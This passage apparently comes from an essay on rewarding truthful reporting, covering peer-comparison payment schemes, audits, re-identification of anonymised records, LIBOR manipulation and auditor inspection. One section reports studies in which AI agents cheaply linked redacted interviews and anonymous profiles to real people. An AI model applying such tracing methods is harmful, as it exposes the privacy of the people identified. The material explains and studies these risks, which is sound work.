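When nobody can check an answer directly, it may be possible to compare it with other people's answers. Suppose three laboratories measure the lead in the same water supply, and the true reading is 8. Each laboratory receives 10 minus the squared difference between its figure and the average of the other two. If the other two honestly report 8, a laboratory receives 10 for reporting 8 and 6 for reporting 6.

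Researchers have developed more elaborate versions of this idea. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) designed rewards to encourage people to report measurements and opinions accurately instead of answering at random. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) combines comparisons between people's answers with payments for their loss of privacy.

A contributor may also want other people's data instead of money. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, study organisations that share data to estimate the same quantity. If they pool everything, one of them can submit invented data and get real data in return. Under the proposed rule, a coordinator uses a random sample of the other organisations' data as a benchmark for each organisation's submission. The coordinator returns that sample unchanged but adds noise to the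 rest, with more noise the further the submission is from the sample. An organisation that invents data therefore tends to get worse data back.

*Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) comes closer to random publication. A broker pays contributors for data and gives each buyer a random subset of what they submit. The incentive to report honestly comes from the payments rather than the subsets, since the broker compares the averages reported by two contributors and pays them less when the averages differ. One contributor can collect almost all of the data, because a single data point from the other is enough to make honest reporting worthwhile.

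These two schemes work mainly with averages. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares whole datasets, including text and images. Its simplest version picks a random value from the other contributors' data and uses one contributor's data to predict what share of the remaining values lie below it. The penalty increases with the prediction error. In experiments, contributors who padded their datasets with AI-generated fakes received larger penalties than honest contributors.

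These comparisons are more reliable when everyone is measuring the same thing, but accident rates differ between firms for legitimate reasons. If the regulator penalised Alder for reporting a figure far from the others' average of 5, an honest report of 6 would bring a larger penalty than a false report of 5.

Comparisons also fail when contributors collude. If the three laboratories agree to report 6 without testing the water, each still receives 10, and one that honestly reported 8 would receive only 6. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that in their marketplace no useful scheme can make honesty the best choice regardless of what others do. When the others collect no data, a contributor can invent data instead of collecting it, and the broker has nothing to compare it with.

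Independent evidence solves this problem. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions* (2019) finds that honest reporting is always worthwhile if the organisation that collects the data has its own test set. Random audits could provide a small amount of such evidence. Suppose the water authority has taken its own measurement of 8, and there is a 10% chance that it compares a laboratory's figure with that measurement instead of with the other laboratories' figures. If the others report 6, the laboratory's best reply is 6.2. Once they all report 6.2, the best reply is about 6.4, and this continues until they all report 8.

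The size of the audit matters more when a false figure has some other benefit. Suppose a client pays each laboratory 0.2 for every point by which it understates the lead. If the reports are only compared with each other, each laboratory does best by reporting 0.1 below the others, so the figures keep falling. With a 10% chance of an independent measurement, they settle at 7, which is 1 point too low. Raising the chance to 50% reduces the understatement to 0.2 points.

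## When published records can be traced to their source

Removing names from published reports weakens the signalling motive only if readers can't work out whose report is whose. They often can, by matching the remaining details to a list that includes names. The best-known case involves a governor of Massachusetts.

In the 1990s, the commission that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers medical records on about 135,000 employees and relatives, and sold a copy to industry. The records omitted names but included each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex alongside diagnoses and medications. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes paying $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which contained the same three details with names. Governor William Weld lived in Cambridge. Six voters on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one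 of those three in his ZIP code, so a medical record with that combination seemed to be his.

The match was less certain than it looks. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, notes that the voter list covered only about 55% of the city's population, so an unregistered man could have had the same three details. From census figures, Barth-Jones estimates a 62% to 66% chance that no other man in the ZIP code shared Weld's birth date. News coverage removed the doubt, because newspapers had reported the hospital, the date and the diagnosis after Weld collapsed at a graduation ceremony. Anyone could have used those facts to find his record without a voter list.

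Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimate a 58% chance that Weld was the only match. Sweeney could also have picked him by luck from several matches, so her overall chance of being right was 77%. Weld had five children, and if the records had listed that number, her chance of being right would have been 99.8%. Someone could identify a firm's record just as easily from an accident reported in the local news.

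### Hiding each record among others

Sweeney proposed a standard for such releases. A release is k-anonymous if each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others on every detail that outsiders could match with another source. Suppose the regulator replaces each firm's town with a region and its headcount with a range, and then publishes six records:

| Region | Workers | Accidents per 100 workers |
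| --- | --- | --- |
| North | 50–99 | 6 |
| North | 50–99 | 6 |
| North | 50–99 | 6 |
| South | 100–199 | 2 |
| South | 100–199 | 4 |
| South | 100–199 | 9 |

This release is 3-anonymous. A customer who knows that Alder is in the north and has 60 workers can't tell which of the three northern records is Alder's. But all three show a rate of 6, so the customer learns Alder's rate.

In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues estimate how often this would happen in a file of 60,000 patients, each with one of three medical conditions. If the publisher hides each patient in a group of five, about 1 group in 81 will contain only one condition, which reveals the conditions of some 740 people. Their alternative standard, ℓ-diversity, also requires the sensitive values within each group to vary. Under that standard, if small northern firms really do all have high accident rates, the regulator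 would have to merge them with safer firms, and the public would not learn that small northern firms are dangerous.

### What a random draw hides

Publishing only a random subset of records also makes it less certain which firm a record describes. Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms and the regulator publishes 250 records, only one of which describes a northern roofing firm with 50 to 99 workers. Other firms whose records were not published may fit the same description. If four firms fit it in total, a customer who assumes that the record is Alder's has a 1 in 4 chance of being right.

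Outsiders usually don't know how many firms fit. Skinner and Elliot, in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata*, show how to estimate the chance that such a match is correct from the release alone. If n₁ combinations of details appear once in the release and n₂ appear exactly twice, the estimate is

qn₁/(qn₁ + 2(1 − q)n₂)

Suppose q = 1/4 and the release contains 60 combinations that appear once and 30 that appear twice. A match to a record that appears only once is then right about 25% of the time. If only 10 combinations appear twice, the figure rises to 50%. Many pairs in the release suggest that look-alikes are common, so a record that appears only once probably has look-alikes among the unpublished records.

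Sampling protects people less when each record contains more detail. Shlomo and Skinner, in *Privacy Protection from Sampling and Perturbation in Survey Microdata*, simulated a population of one million people with 16 yes-or-no characteristics and drew samples of 5,000. Only 2.4% of the records that were unique in the sample were also unique in the population. But 16 such characteristics allow 65,536 combinations, an average of about 15 people for each. Rocher and colleagues estimate that 15 ordinary demographic details, many with more than two possible values, would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. They reject the claim that sampling gives people plausible deniability, because their model can estimate from a 1% sample whether a particular match is likely to be right.

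The protection disappears if outsiders know whose records are in the sample. Suppose the regulator writes to the 250 firms it has drawn, and Alder mentions the letter to a customer. The customer now knows that Alder's record is in the release and can identify it, because only one record there fits Alder. Statisticians call this response knowledge, and Shlomo and Skinner warn that it can enormously increase the risk of identification.

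Outsiders can also trace records, despite the draw, by listing the whole population. Barth-Jones doubts that an outsider could do this for a city, but accepts that it may be possible for a small or isolated group. In Alder's industry, a customer could look up the region, size and type of work of all twenty firms. If no other firm matches Alder on all three, any published record with those details must be Alder's, whether the regulator publishes five records or twenty.

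### When only a few firms report

If twenty firms report and the regulator publishes every record without names or other details, a customer who guesses which record is Alder's has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. With five firms, as might happen in a scheme for the few companies that build the most advanced AI systems, the chance is 1 in 5. Each of the other four firms has a 1 in 4 chance, because it can rule out its own record.

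The accident rate alone may reveal which firm a record came from. Suppose the five firms have 51, 60, 80, 120 and 200 workers, and one record shows a rate of 5.88 accidents per 100 workers. Only the firm with 51 workers could have that rate, by having three accidents. If the regulator rounds the rate to 6, the record could belong to any of the firms except the one with 60 workers.

Statistical agencies generally don't release individual records from business surveys, according to Shlomo and Skinner. These surveys often cover a large share of the firms in an industry, and a few firms are much bigger than the rest.

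### How repeated releases add up

Each new release gives readers more to match. If the regulator draws five of the twenty firms every year, Alder has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in ten years. Releases of the same data can also together identify a firm that none of them would identify alone. Suppose one table lists accident rates by region and another lists them by firm size. If only one firm has a rate of 6.3, a reader can join its two entries and learn that it is, for example, a small firm in the north. Sweeney's solution is to base every later release on the first one and never give more detail than it did. A poor choice of categories in the first year would then be hard to correct.

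Publishing only averages can still reveal what a single firm reported. Suppose Alder honestly reports 6, and the regulator publishes an average of 5.05 for all twenty firms. Alder then leaves the industry, and the regulator reissues the average for the other nineteen, which is 5.00. Twenty times 5.05 is 101, nineteen times 5.00 is 95, and the difference is Alder's 6. If the regulator had rounded the averages to 5.1 and 5.0, readers could have worked out only that Alder's rate was between about 5 and 9.

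Differential privacy makes this build-up easier to track. According to the University of Washington course page, two releases that each satisfy the standard at ε together satisfy it at 2ε, so a publisher can set a limit on the total ε in advance.

### Tracing has become cheap

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examines the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. Using widely available AI tools, Li linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were dissertations with a single author, which identified the scientist with certainty. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and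 that it had not intended the redaction as a privacy safeguard. Li warns that more interviews may become traceable as the scientists publish work that was still in progress.

In other tests, AI-based methods did much better than older ones. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to match online profiles that belonged to the same person. The AI-based methods found up to 68% of the true matches while keeping 90% of the proposed matches correct, whereas the best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used film ratings that Netflix had released without names. AI agents given the least information identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

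A table of regions and accident rates contains far fewer clues than an interview. But if the regulator also published written descriptions of accidents, these tools would have much more to search for.

### How traceability restores the signalling motive

If Alder expects customers to trace its record, a false low figure can impress them again. Suppose again that impressing customers is worth 10 and the penalty is 30, but that the regulator publishes every record without names. If customers have a chance t of tracing Alder's record, its expected gain from an undetected lie is 10t. The honesty condition then gives the following results:

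| Chance that customers trace the record | Expected gain from an undetected lie | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 5 | 2 | 6% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 14% |
| Certain | 10 | 25% |

If auditors have a 10% chance of catching a lie, honesty is the better choice unless the chance of tracing a record to its source exceeds one in three. A regulator that assumes the records are anonymous may therefore audit too little. Publishing only a random quarter of the records reduces this risk, because a detection chance of about 8% is then enough to make honesty the better choice, even if every published record can be traced.

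Alder's decision depends on what it believes when it files. If firms think that outsiders can trace them, removing names will not make them more honest, even if nobody ever tries to trace them. A firm that reports a flattering false figure may also help customers identify its record, for instance by advertising its exact headcount. These studies measure how often tracing succeeds, but do not test whether people who expect to be traced report less honestly.

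### What the remedies cost

Coarser categories make matching harder. US health privacy rules now limit publishers to a patient's year of birth and an area much larger than a full ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that Weld would have shared his details with about 7,300 other men under these rules. In a 2011 government test, statisticians used commercial data to try to identify about 15,000 patients from records that followed the rules, and correctly identified only two. That test predates the new AI tools. Barth-Jones also warns that altering records to make them k-anonymous can distort the relationships that researchers want to study, often without the researchers noticing.

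With few firms, the regulator has to remove nearly every detail from the records it publishes. If there are twenty firms and each must be in a group of at least five with identical published details, there can be no more than four groups. Two yes-or-no details already create four groups, and each group is large enough only if the firms happen to divide evenly.

Delaying publication makes a traced figure less valuable. If customers award contracts every January and the figures come out a year late, Alder can't win any of that year's contracts by reporting a false 4. But the public also learns a year late that an industry has become dangerous. The delay doesn't make tracing harder, since more outside information may be available by then.

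The regulator could also pool several years of records without saying which year each comes from. With five firms and three years, it would publish fifteen records. Three would be Alder's, so a blind guess would still be right one time in five. But customers could not tell whether a low figure was recent. The regulator could instead publish each firm's three-year average. A 2-point lie in one year would move Alder's figure by only 0.67, although lying every year would still move it by 2. The average would also hide recent changes. If a firm's rate was 5 for two years and then jumped to 8, the published figure would be 6.

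Noise leaves the record traceable but makes its contents less certain. If the regulator adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2, a customer who finds Alder's record can tell only that Alder reported a rate within about 4 points of the published one. A worker who knows the true rate can't use the published figure to prove that Alder lied. The noise also raises the standard error of an average of five records from 0.77 to about 1.2, though it would add much less uncertainty to an average of 250. The regulator should add the noise once and reuse the result, because readers could average out the errors if each release had new ones.

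Shlomo and Skinner also list swapping, in which the publisher exchanges details between records. If the regulator swapped two firms' regions, the industry average would stay correct, but comparisons between regions would not.

### Catching a collector who leaks

Firms also have to trust the regulator with the names it keeps. Golle, McSherry and Mironov (2008), in *Data Collection with Self-Enforcing Privacy*, designed a way to penalize collectors of sensitive data for leaking it. They state, but do not test, that people answer less accurately when they don't trust the collector.

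In the simplest version, the collector puts up a bond and chooses a secret string of 160 zeros and ones. It encrypts and publishes each digit, and anyone who works out the whole string can claim the bond. Respondents then send encrypted yes-or-no answers that only the collector can read. Some participants, called bounty hunters, instead send a disguised copy of one of the collector's encrypted digits. They can't read this bait, and the collector can't tell it from a real answer.

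If the collector sells the answers, it also reveals digits of its secret string. Bounty hunters who obtain enough of the leaked data can reconstruct the string and claim the bond. If the collector leaks nothing, they have no practical way to reconstruct it, so they can't succeed with a false accusation. The bond keeps the collector honest, just as the penalty F keeps the reporters honest.

The scheme needs many respondents. In one example, a tenth of the submissions are baits and the leaked answers are right three-quarters of the time. The bounty hunters then need about 12,800 leaked answers, far more than twenty firms would supply. An auditor who checked a bait against a firm's records could also mistake it for misreporting, because baits are not real answers.

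In the simplest version, the collector can't safely publish even a total. Golle and colleagues also offer versions that let it publish results with enough noise to satisfy differential privacy. All of them detect a leak only if the data reach the bounty hunters, so a buyer who keeps the data private would go unnoticed. They also can't stop outsiders from tracing records that the regulator has deliberately published.

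## The LIBOR interest rate as a test case

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of banks' answers to a question about their own borrowing costs. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes how it worked before the reforms that followed the scandal. Just after 11 a.m. on every London business day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks in a given currency for a given period, such as three months. Thomson Reuters discarded roughly the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. The public then saw the average and each bank's answer, identified by name.

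LIBOR covered ten currencies and fifteen loan periods, which made 150 rates a day, each set from the answers of a panel of 6 to 18 banks. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion used these rates. Euribor, the equivalent for the euro, had a panel of 43 banks and discarded only about 15% of answers at each end. Euribor banks estimated the rate one sound bank would charge another, whereas LIBOR banks had to state the rate they themselves would pay.

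A bank often had no recent loan to base its answer on. *A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017) cites a finding that on some days in 2012 nobody made a one-month or six-month loan of this kind, even in US dollars. An auditor could hardly prove an estimate false without a loan to compare it with, so the detection rate, d, was low for many of the 150 rates.

### Looking sound and making money

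Barclays had both motives to misreport. Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, recounts what US regulators found there. In September 2007, Barclays submitted the panel's highest figures for several dollar rates, and a Bloomberg columnist asked what was wrong with the bank. Senior managers then told the staff who submitted the rates to keep their figures from standing out. On 29 November, the staff thought 5.50% was the right figure for one dollar rate. Their supervisor warned that this would put Barclays 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) above the other banks, and they settled on 5.30%.

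This was the signalling motive. The managers also believed that other banks were understating their rates for the same reason, which made an honest answer seem more damaging.

Youle cites a comparison of banks' LIBOR answers with other measures of their borrowing costs. The answers were 10 to 30 basis points lower just after the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, but showed no clear gap at other times. Banks trying to look financially sound would produce this pattern, because a high answer hurts a bank most when people are already wondering which bank will fail next.

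The influence motive came from traders whose profits depended on the published rate. Their requests at Barclays went back to at least 2005, before the crisis, and continued into 2009. Some asked for higher rates, which a bank that only wanted to look safe would have had no reason to submit. In February 2006, one trader wanted the three-month dollar rate kept low for the next three settings and then pushed up. Baesler (2016), in *Do two Libor reforms reduce the effect of incentives on submitted rates?*, quotes another who asked for a very low one-month rate and high three-month and six-month rates on the same day.

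Barclays agreed to pay more than $400 million in 2012. Coulter and his co-authors note that the UK regulator also found more than 1,000 improper submissions that UBS had made without help from other banks.

### How a discarded answer still moves the rate

Discarding the extreme answers seems to protect the average from a lone liar. Eisl and colleagues show why it doesn't, using the seven answers for the three-month Australian dollar rate on 29 June 2012:

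3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02, 4.03

With seven banks, the rules discarded one answer at each end. The middle five average 4.004%. Now suppose the bank that answered 3.90 says 4.03 instead. The answers become:

3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02, 4.03, 4.03

The calculation again discards the highest and lowest answers, and the remaining five average 4.012%. The rate has risen by 0.8 basis points, even though the lying bank's answer didn't count before and needn't count now. When the bank moved up from the bottom of the list, the 3.99 became the lowest answer and was discarded, and a 4.03 entered the average. The increase is the difference between those two answers divided by five, or 0.04/5.

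Under the same formula, a bank could have pushed the rate down much further that day. If the bank at 4.03 had submitted 3.90, that 3.90 would have replaced a 4.02 in the average and lowered the rate by 2.4 basis points.

Trimming does limit the effect of absurd lies. If the lowest bank had answered 10%, the trimmed average would still have been 4.012%, whereas a plain average of all seven answers would have risen by 87 basis points. A bank that wants to raise the rate gains nothing by going above the other banks' highest answer, and a more extreme answer is more likely to get it caught, so its best lie is close to the cut-off.

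Youle used this to test whether banks lied to benefit their trading positions. If banks were aiming at the cut-offs, their answers should cluster there more than their borrowing costs would explain. Youle estimated how the banks' answers normally moved together and found strong evidence of extra clustering in the dollar rates, some of it well after the worst of the crisis. A bank that cared only about its image would have had no reason to aim for the cut-offs. The result also suggests this kind of lying was more common than the few embarrassing emails implied.

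Such a test can't show which answers were false. According to Eisl and colleagues, the highest and lowest dollar answers were on average 12 basis points apart, and banks often moved from one end of the list to the other within days. A bank whose answer jumped might have been lying or responding honestly to a change in its need for cash. Investigators built their cases on emails and phone calls instead.

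### What a larger panel or a different average would do

To estimate how far banks could have moved three-month rates, Eisl and colleagues took the actual answers for each day from January 2005 to June 2012, changed the lowest answer to match the highest, and recalculated the rate. They repeated this with the lowest two and the lowest three answers to represent banks working together. The table shows the average change in basis points under three ways of setting the rate. Panel sizes are from the end of the period.

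| Method and number of liars | Australian dollar LIBOR (7 banks) | US dollar LIBOR (18 banks) | Euribor (43 banks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed average, one bank | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Random draw, one bank | 1.11 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Median, one bank | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trimmed average, three banks | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Random draw, three banks | 3.48 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Median, three banks | 3.82 | 1.14 | 0.27 |

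These figures show what banks could have done and don't measure how often any of them did it. Even small shifts could be worth a lot of money. Eisl and colleagues cite Deutsche Bank's calculation that in September 2008 it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point the rate moved. With that exposure, a shift of 0.45 basis points would have been worth about €31 million.

The effect of a lie was much smaller in the larger panels, as the Wheatley Review had argued it would be. But panel size isn't the only difference between the three columns, because Euribor also used a different question and discarded a smaller share of the answers. The effect also depends on how spread out the answers are, so a benchmark is easiest to move in a crisis, when people most need it to be accurate. When banks' borrowing costs diverged after June 2007, the average shift that three banks could cause in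 the dollar rate rose from 0.16 to 2.15 basis points, although the panel was about the same size.

Enlarging a LIBOR panel could also have made the answers more varied, because the new banks might have been weaker or shorter of cash than the old ones. Eisl and colleagues suggest that a large panel suits the Euribor question better. That question asks about a hypothetical bank, which should also weaken the signalling motive, since a high answer would not be an admission about the respondent's own bank. But the answers would be harder to audit, because a hypothetical bank has no loans that an auditor could compare with the answer, as they could for LIBOR.

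The random draw in the table trims the answers as usual, then picks one of the remaining answers as the day's rate. It was meant to stop banks from predicting the result of a lie. In the example of 29 June, the honest answers would have produced a rate of 3.99, 4.00, 4.01 or 4.02, depending on the draw. The lie raises four of the five possible picks by one basis point and leaves the other unchanged, so its average effect is 0.8 basis points, the same as under the trimmed average.

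The full data show much the same result, because using a random subset doesn't change the expected influence of a report. But the random draw made the effect less predictable, raising its standard deviation for the Australian rate from 1.28 to 1.98 basis points. The added randomness might deter a cautious trader, but it would also have made the rate more erratic for borrowers and lenders even if every bank had been honest.

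NYU Stern's press release, *New Research Proposes a New Method to Set LIBOR Rates*, goes further and says that a random draw "exacerbates" the problem of manipulation. The January 2013 version of the paper doesn't support this. It finds that the draw makes the outcome more volatile and doesn't reduce the average effect of a lie. The small differences in the table go in both directions.

The median, or middle answer, did better. It reduced the effect of a single liar by about a third on average, with reductions ranging from 13% for the Australian rate to 52% for Euribor. It doesn't help every day. On 29 June 2012, the lie would have moved the median by one basis point, from 4.00 to 4.01, compared with 0.8 basis points for the trimmed average.

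The median also fails when nearly half of a small panel lies. If the three lowest banks had all reported 4.03 that day, the median would have been 4.03. This is why the median has the largest three-bank effect in the Australian column. When three of seven banks agree to lie, no way of combining the answers gives much protection.

### Hiding the names for three months

HM Treasury's Wheatley Review recommended the three-month delay to weaken both motives. Daily publication was originally meant to make the process transparent and banks publicly accountable for their answers, but the review judged that the harm now outweighed this benefit. The delay makes it harder to plan a lie for profit. In the Australian example, the lying bank needed to know that the top answer would be about 4.03. A bank that can't see the other banks' recent answers has to guess that number, unless traders at those banks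 share it.

Publishing banks' answers had also helped to expose the problem. In 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* compared the answers with the cost of insuring the banks' debts against default, and argued that the answers were too low. Youle credits the article with bringing the strange behaviour of the rates to public attention. Reporters can still make this comparison after three months, but they can no longer challenge a bank while its answer is news. Youle writes that anonymity makes sense against lies told to protect a bank's reputation, but warns that it could encourage lies told to benefit trading positions, because it makes them harder to detect. Removing names from accident reports has the same two opposing effects.

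The delay was one part of a ten-point plan, and several other parts would have made lying riskier. Banks would have to keep records of their transactions and use them to support their answers, and outside auditors would check the banks regularly. The review also recommended making manipulation of LIBOR a crime that the financial regulator could prosecute, which would raise the penalty, F.

The review proposed dropping rates with too few loans behind them so that the remaining ones would be easier to check. This could have reduced the number of rates from 150 to 20. By 2016 there were 35. Because these changes were introduced together, any later improvement in LIBOR would be weak evidence of what the delay achieved by itself.

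### An experiment on temporary anonymity

Baesler tested the delay separately, using four classes of accounting students. Each student imagined lending part of a larger loan and stated the interest rate they wanted. The rate for the whole loan was the average of the middle half of the class's answers, as with LIBOR. Each student received that rate in dollars, rounded to the nearest dollar, so everyone gained, at least slightly, from a higher average.

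All the students saw eight roughly similar loans with an average rate of 6.3%. About half also saw a loan that closely matched their own, again at 6.3%. In two classes, the students knew that a screen would immediately show each student's name and rate. In the other two, classmates could see the names and rates only by visiting the experimenter's office the following term, about seven weeks later. Baesler also asked the students to guess the average rate their classmates had requested.

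| Average answer (%) | Names shown at once | Names hidden until next term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own rate, with a matching loan | 6.67 | 6.79 |
| Own rate, without one | 6.85 | 6.88 |
| Guess about classmates, with a matching loan | 6.76 | 6.93 |
| Guess about classmates, without one | 6.99 | 7.11 |

Every comparison shows higher rates under temporary anonymity, but the evidence is weak. For the rates that students requested themselves, a difference this large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.53). For their guesses about classmates, the probability is 17%, or 8% counting only differences in the direction Baesler predicted. Baesler relies on the 8% figure, which is still above the usual 5% threshold.

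Guesses about classmates are not themselves misreports, but they may affect behaviour. Baesler points out that people who think everyone else is inflating their figures may start to do the same, and the Barclays managers justified their low answers partly by pointing to other banks.

The design has other limits. Baesler assigned anonymity to whole classes, and not at random, so the classes may have differed for other reasons. All four classes had an average close to $7, and one student could hardly have changed the payment. Students whose names appeared at once may also have felt pressure to ask for more on behalf of the class, which would hide some of the effect of anonymity.

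Most importantly, the students had a profit motive but no signalling motive, since a lender who asks for a high rate doesn't look short of money. The experiment could therefore detect the harm a delay might do but not the benefit the Wheatley Review expected from it, so it can't show whether the delay made LIBOR more honest overall.

The evidence that a matching loan lowers answers is a little stronger, though again only for the guesses (p = 0.06, or 0.03 in a one-sided test). This gives some support to the review's proposal to keep only rates backed by real loans.

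### Using loans instead of answers

A benchmark can also use the rates on loans that banks have actually made. To push up such a benchmark, a bank has to borrow at above the market rate. Overpaying by 10 basis points on a three-month loan costs $2,500 if the loan is for $10 million and $250,000 if it is for $1 billion.

Duffie and Dworczak proposed a benchmark of this kind in 2014. As Coulter and colleagues describe it, the administrator knows that banks may have distorted some transactions and chooses how much weight to give each one to limit the damage. Larger loans get more weight, probably because, given the costs above, a bank could cheaply move an equally weighted benchmark with a few small loans. The administrator doesn't fine or question banks, and the model covers only one bank's transactions.

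Basing the benchmark on real loans doesn't end manipulation. In a summary of their proposal, Coulter et al. point to currency benchmarks based on trades within a 60-second window, which traders gamed by timing their deals. A bank will still make distorted trades if the resulting shift in the rate earns it more on its contracts than the trades cost. A loan-based benchmark also needs enough loans, and there may be very few in a crisis.

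### Making banks act on their answers

Coulter and colleagues would also base LIBOR on actual loans, but they add a way to find out what the rates should have been. After the administrator has set the day's rate, it asks each bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend to each of the others, then draws a random threshold rate. If any banks have offered to lend at or below the threshold, the administrator picks one of them at random, and that bank has to lend at the threshold rate.

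Suppose a bank would just break even by lending to a rival at 4.00%. If it says 4.10% and the threshold is 4.05%, it misses a loan that would have made a profit. If it says 3.90% and the threshold is 3.95%, it may have to lend at a loss. Its answer affects only whether it might lend, and the threshold determines what it earns, so it does best by saying 4.00%.

The administrator takes the loan itself rather than forcing the rival to borrow. It repays the loan only if a similar loan to the rival would have been repaid, so the lender faces the same risk as if it had lent to the rival.

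The answers about lending don't enter LIBOR, so a bank can't use them to help its traders. The administrator uses them to judge the loans that do enter LIBOR. It calculates a comparison rate for each bank, leaving out that bank's own loans and answers, and fines the bank based on how far the rates on its loans are from the comparison rate. In the model, the best comparison rate always includes the answers about lending but sometimes leaves out the other banks' loans, because those may be distorted too.

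The fine grows with the square of the gap. Suppose a bank earns 100 for each basis point LIBOR rises, and the panel makes 100 loans in all. Paying m basis points too much on one loan raises LIBOR by m/100, so the bank earns m. If the overpayment costs it m²/2, its best choice is to overpay by 1 basis point. A fine of 2m², measured from the rate the bank would honestly have paid, raises the total cost to 2.5m² and reduces the best overpayment to 0.2 basis points.

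In general, if a bank gains R from a one-point rise in LIBOR, the panel makes N loans, and δ and a set how steeply the cost of overpaying and the fine increase (this a is not the audit probability), the bank overpays by

R/(N(δ + a))

The distortion shrinks as the fine or the number of loans increases, but never reaches zero. When the fine depends on the square of the gap, the first tiny overpayment costs almost nothing, so a bank always gains by cheating a little. The benchmark is still right on average in the model, because some banks want a higher rate and others a lower one. Honest banks also pay some fines, since their loans differ from the comparison rate for ordinary reasons. The administrator can return enough money to make the average payment zero.

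The proposal can substitute for an audit when there are no records to inspect. An auditor can't look up the lowest rate at which a bank would have lent, but the risk of having to make the loan gives the bank a reason to state that rate truthfully. Coulter and colleagues mention that Australia and Israel have used similar approaches, in which banks may have to lend at the rates they state. In their own model, the administrator could use the banks' answers to set LIBOR directly when there were too few loans. The answers would then affect the benchmark, so a bank with a large trading position might profit from lying even if it occasionally had to make a bad loan.

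The results depend on some generous assumptions, including that banks know the market rates for each other's loans. Banks could still collude, though parts of the scheme make this harder. The random threshold also costs money, because the administrator sometimes has to borrow at well above the market rate.

### The move away from LIBOR

The Wheatley Review recommended repairing LIBOR because replacing it quickly could have disrupted markets and led to lawsuits over existing contracts. Within five years, regulators were planning to replace it. In July 2017, Andrew Bailey, the head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, indicated that another rate, SONIA, would replace sterling LIBOR by 2022. According to Coulter and colleagues, regulators had decided that banks no longer made enough of the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure. The United States was likely to move to a rate based on loans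 secured by collateral.

SONIA, the Sterling Overnight Index Average, is based on the rates of actual overnight loans. When the Wheatley Review described it in 2012, the figures came from the brokers who arranged the loans, so the banks didn't report on themselves. These figures were closer to the wages that Danish employers report to the tax office than to the income that a plumber declares. But an overnight rate doesn't directly show what a bank would pay to borrow for three months, which many LIBOR contracts relied on.

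## Company accounts and the inspection of auditors

Calculating a benchmark interest rate requires only an average of banks' figures, but someone thinking of buying shares in Alder needs to know Alder's own profit. A list of twenty unnamed profits wouldn't show which was Alder's, and a random five of them might omit Alder's altogether. Companies that sell shares to the public therefore publish their accounts in full, under their own names. Markets also need accurate accounts to price shares efficiently, according to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

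This does not weaken the signalling motive, because managers' pay often depends on short-term earnings. According to the brief, stricter disclosure rules reduce misreporting but can lead managers to distort their investments instead. Alder could raise this year's profit by cancelling research that would have been profitable later, and every figure in its accounts would still be true. In the brief's model, stopping all misreporting through regulation would lower the average firm's value by 5.7%, although the best level of regulation is still stricter than the current one.

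Company accounts carry the company's name, so only the checking can be anonymous. A company hires an audit firm to examine its accounts, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) then inspects some of that firm's audits. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB's inspection reports name the audit firm but not the client.

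### How inspectors choose audits

Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Its *Basics of Inspections* explains that inspectors choose most audits because they seem risky and draw the rest at random, to be less predictable. Inspectors choose only after the audits are complete, and the firm has no say in the choice, so it can't reserve its careful work for the audits that will be inspected.

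PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers one of the "Big Four" firms, which together audit about 80% of the US stock market by value. Inspectors reviewed 64 of KPMG's audits. They chose 48 based on risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies emerging problems chose the other 4.

Suppose a firm audits 600 companies, 100 of which look risky. If inspectors choose 48 of the risky ones, each has a 48% chance of inspection. Assuming inspectors always notice careless work, a penalty slightly larger than the gain from it would deter it on these audits. Inspectors also pick 12 audits at random, which gives an audit that looks safe only about a 2% chance of inspection, so the penalty there would have to be 49 times the gain. Without the random draw, no penalty would deter careless work on safe-looking clients.

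The PCAOB can change this mix. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, requires it to inspect audits but lets it choose which ones, so its random draw, like OSHA's, is only a partial commitment.

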